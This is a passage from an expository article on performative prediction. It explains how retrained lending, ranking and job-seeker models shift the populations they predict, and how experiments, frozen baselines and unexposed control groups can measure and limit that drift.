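In their example, every applicant would repay. A single feature x equals −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest, and the model's estimated probability of repayment rises with θx. θ ranges from 0 to some maximum, and the lender accepts applicants for whom θx is at least 0. With complete records, the best choice is θ = 0, because a positive θ gives low scores to the 90%, who would also repay. But once the lender deploys any positive θ, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ to its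 maximum. The error then equals the full width of the parameter set, and the lender's records contain no data that would correct it.

Selective records distort measures of drift too. Suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender accepts everyone above 0.5. Then 75% of its borrowers repay. If it raises the cut-off to 0.6, the recorded repayment rate rises 5 points to 80%, although no applicant has changed. Changes in behaviour among rejected applicants don't appear in the repayment records.

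Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. For each rejected applicant, the lender uses similar accepted applicants to estimate a range for the chance of repayment. If that chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants, and an accepted applicant one unit away has a 70% chance, the range is 55% to 85%. The lender then trains its model against a smooth version of the worst case within these ranges.

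Let e be the largest error that missing outcomes introduce into one round of retraining. As with sampling error, when κ is below 1 the models end up within e/(1 − κ) of the true stable model, so the population ends up within εe/(1 − κ) of the stable population. With ε = κ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the extra displacement can be as large as 0.45.

In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds, the method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives tested, including retraining on accepted applicants only. Pooling data from past rounds hardly helped, presumably because the old records have the same gap.

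Valdrighi and colleagues had assumed that the constant, 0.15, was known. When the lender used this correct value, its final model was 0.212 from the stable one. Oddly, understating the constant by half reduced the distance to 0.159, while overstating it by half increased the distance to 0.282. Understating it is still risky, because too small a constant can produce ranges that exclude the truth. A lender that applies a strict cut-off can't learn the right value from accepted applicants alone, so Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

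Random acceptance would also help with monitoring. A lender that would reject 20,000 applicants a month but accepts 1% of them at random gets 200 repayment records from a group whose repayment it would otherwise never observe. It can use these to estimate the group's repayment rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

### Sensitivity defined on predictions

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, define their prediction-based version of sensitivity by the condition

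χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε × (the average squared difference between the predictions of f and f′),

where f and f′ are two models and the average runs over the baseline population. The χ² divergence on the left compares how likely each data point is under the two populations. With this condition, repeated retraining can converge even if the loss is not convex in the network's parameters. (A notice on the published paper refers readers to a later version for a corrected form of the convergence theorem.)

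This makes one half of the estimation problem much easier. A site can run two models on its stored baseline records and calculate the difference in predictions before it deploys either. If Z is the largest distance between two data points, an inequality that Mofakhami and colleagues quote then limits the movement of the population:

W1(D(f), D(f′)) ≤ Z × √(ε/2) × (the root-mean-square difference in predictions).

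If Z = 10 hours, ε = 0.02 and the predictions differ by half an hour, the two populations are at most half an hour apart.

The condition fails if one population contains data that could not occur in the other, because the χ² divergence is then infinite. For example, if visitors to the watch-time site watch for between 0 and 3 hours and a new model adds 6 minutes to everyone's viewing, some people will watch for longer than anyone did before, so the site fails the condition. The condition suits populations in which the model changes how common each kind of data point is without creating new kinds. Mofakhami and colleagues give the example of social-media users who revise and resubmit posts that a filter has rejected.

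Using W1 on the left would allow small movements like these, but the guarantee would no longer hold. For any ε, Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which retraining alternates between two models forever. The feature in their example switches between 1.5ε and 2.5ε, so the population moves by ε in every round. Whichever distance one chooses, ε has to cover every pair of models, so past deployments give only a lower limit on ε.

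### What the credit simulations measure

The best-known simulations in this field report how far apart successive classifiers are, not how far people have moved from the baseline. In the simulation of Perdomo and colleagues one can derive the second from the classifier's weights. Each applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term rewards a low predicted risk of default, and the second penalizes change. Setting the slope to zero gives the shift of −εθ already described. This shift is the same for every applicant, so net displacement is exactly ε‖θ_S‖, where θ_S is the part of θ for the features applicants can control.

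The published plots show distances between classifiers, so they fall to zero when retraining converges, however far applicants have moved. For example, if the final weights have length 0.04, applicants have moved by 0.0004 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 and by a full standard deviation at ε = 25.

Brown and colleagues ran their version for 300 rounds, with ε set to 1, 25 and 75. They compared retraining in every round with retraining in every third round, after all the groups had caught up. At ε = 1 and 25, the slower schedule needed fewer retrainings to converge but took more time. For ε below 75, accuracy became high long before the classifiers stopped changing, so anyone monitoring accuracy alone would have thought the system had settled while applicants were still adjusting.

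Population-wide averages also did not show a difference between the groups. At ε = 25, with retraining every round, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group over the first ten rounds. The difference later disappeared as the less-informed groups caught up.

### What the job-seeker records measure

Rodemann and colleagues come closer to a field measurement with German employment records, in which about 3% of people changed a feature within 14 days. If we treat the 60,147 people as a random sample, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 3.13% on the share in the wider population, with 95% confidence. If the data are scaled so that no two people are more than 1 apart, the first shift in the sample is at most 0.030, and a budget of 0.2 would allow κ up to 0.85.

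That calculation treats every change as an effect of the predictions, but many people would update their details or find work in the two weeks after losing a job even without a model.

The paper's headline figure of 0.3 concerns the retrained model's accuracy and doesn't measure how far anyone moved. With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the shifted sample by at most about 0.3. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this bound and the share of people who changed for 0.29. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale.

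The researchers also simulated job training for between 1% and 50% of a second group of 41,585 people, assuming that the training always worked. The guarantee on accuracy weakened as more people received training. The simulation shows how intervening makes learning harder, but the researchers set the size of the response themselves.

Rodemann and colleagues also suggest pooling the share of people who change over several rounds, which gives a narrower interval. When the goal is to monitor drift, pooling could hide a trend. If 1%, 3% and 5% of people change in three successive rounds, the pooled figure is 3%, and the share in the next round may well be above 5%.

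### What a short experiment can show

Field experiments on ranking systems typically assign users at random to one of two versions and compare the groups' behaviour. Because assignment is random, this measures the immediate effect well. It can also show the direction of the response, which strongly affects drift. If κ = 0.9 and the first shift is 0.05 hours (3 minutes), a one-parameter system with a straight-line response ends up 30 minutes from the baseline if people follow the predictions, but only about a minute and a half from it if they go against them.

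The size of the cumulative effect is much harder to learn this way, even from a long experiment. Suppose the watch-time site has ε = 0.9 and tests its ranking on a random 5% of visitors, but trains one model on everyone's records. Because the other 95% keep watching for 1 hour, the overall mean and the model's prediction settle at 1.047 hours. The tested visitors settle at 1 + 0.9 × 1.047 = 1.94 hours, so the measured effect is 0.94 hours. After a full launch the effect would be 9 hours, because the model would then train entirely on viewing that it had influenced.

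A better design gives the test group its own model, trained only on that group's records. In this example, the group would then drift by the full 9 hours. If people influence one another, the group should also be as isolated as possible, such as a single city, because a scattered sample would miss most of the social effect.

To measure persistence, the site needs a different test. It ends the experiment, gives both groups the same model, and measures how much of the difference between them remains. If the groups differ by 0.50 hours on the last day of the experiment and by 0.45 hours one round later, 90% of the difference has survived. Like the ratios above, this gives a lower limit on a, because some other difference might fade more slowly.

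### A frozen baseline and an unexposed group

No estimate made before launch is very reliable, so the site has to keep measuring afterwards. It should store a sample of records from before the first deployment, along with the definitions and sampling method, and compare every later population with that sample. Comparing each week only with the week before misses slow drift. On the site where ε = 0.9 and 1% of visitors adjust each week, an alarm set at 3 minutes a week never sounds, but the site exceeds its 12-minute budget in week 23.

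The site needs a randomly chosen group who never see the model's recommendations, because a frozen baseline can't separate the model's effect from outside changes. It has to set this group aside before launch, because people who have already changed are not a clean comparison. For example, if habits keep 99% of their strength from week to week, visitors who stop seeing recommendations still have 59% of their extra viewing a year later.

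The unexposed group can still change because of the model, for example by copying friends who use it. Suppose everyone watched for 1 hour before launch, and exposed visitors now watch for 2 hours and unexposed visitors for 1.4. Comparing the two groups suggests an effect of 0.6 hours, but the 0.4-hour rise among unexposed visitors could come from an outside trend or from the influence of exposed visitors. A third group, in a region where the site never launched, could help separate the two. If viewing there has risen to 1.1 hours and outside trends are the same in both places, the trend accounts for 0.1 hours of the rise and social influence for the other 0.3. The model's effect on exposed visitors is then 0.9 hours, not 0.6.

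### Projecting the drift still to come

The site can estimate the remaining drift by multiplying the latest shift by r/(1 − r), where r is the ratio of that shift to the one before. This assumes that later shifts keep shrinking by the same factor. The site should act when the displacement so far plus this projection exceeds B. The table gives the projection for a latest shift of 0.009 hours, or 32 seconds.

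| Ratio r | Movement still to come |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 seconds |
| 0.9 | 5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 53 minutes |
| 0.999 | 9 hours |

Weekly surveys can't measure a ratio this close to 1. With shifts of 0.009 hours and a standard deviation of 1 hour, estimating the ratio with a standard error of 0.05 requires about 30 million visitors per survey, and that error is still far too large to tell 0.99 from 0.999. Longer intervals work better because the difference compounds. The second year's movement is 95% of the first year's at r = 0.999 and 59% at r = 0.99, so three yearly surveys of 11,000 visitors each would be enough to tell them apart. But an estimated yearly ratio of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05 is still consistent with a ratio of 1, at which drift has no limit.

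The projection also fails if the ratio rises later. Suppose 0.5 hours of the first shift comes from a response that halves each round, and 0.01 hours comes from one that shrinks by only 1% each round. After two rounds the ratio is 0.51 and the projection is another 0.27 hours of drift, but the actual remaining drift is 1.23 hours. The ratio may also rise because the response steepens. If mean viewing is 1 + 0.5θ up to a prediction of 1.5 hours and rises by 3 hours for each additional hour predicted, the first two shifts are 0.5 and 0.25 hours, which looks safe, but the next two are 0.75 and 2.25 hours. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to stop retraining at once, even if most of the budget is left.

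Freezing the model may not be enough when people respond slowly, because the population can still move by as much as the latest shift times a/(1 − a). On the site where 1% of visitors adjust each week, drift would still exceed the 12-minute budget if the site froze its first model after one week. To stay within the budget, the site would have to withdraw the model or cut the prediction from 1 hour to about 0.22 hours.
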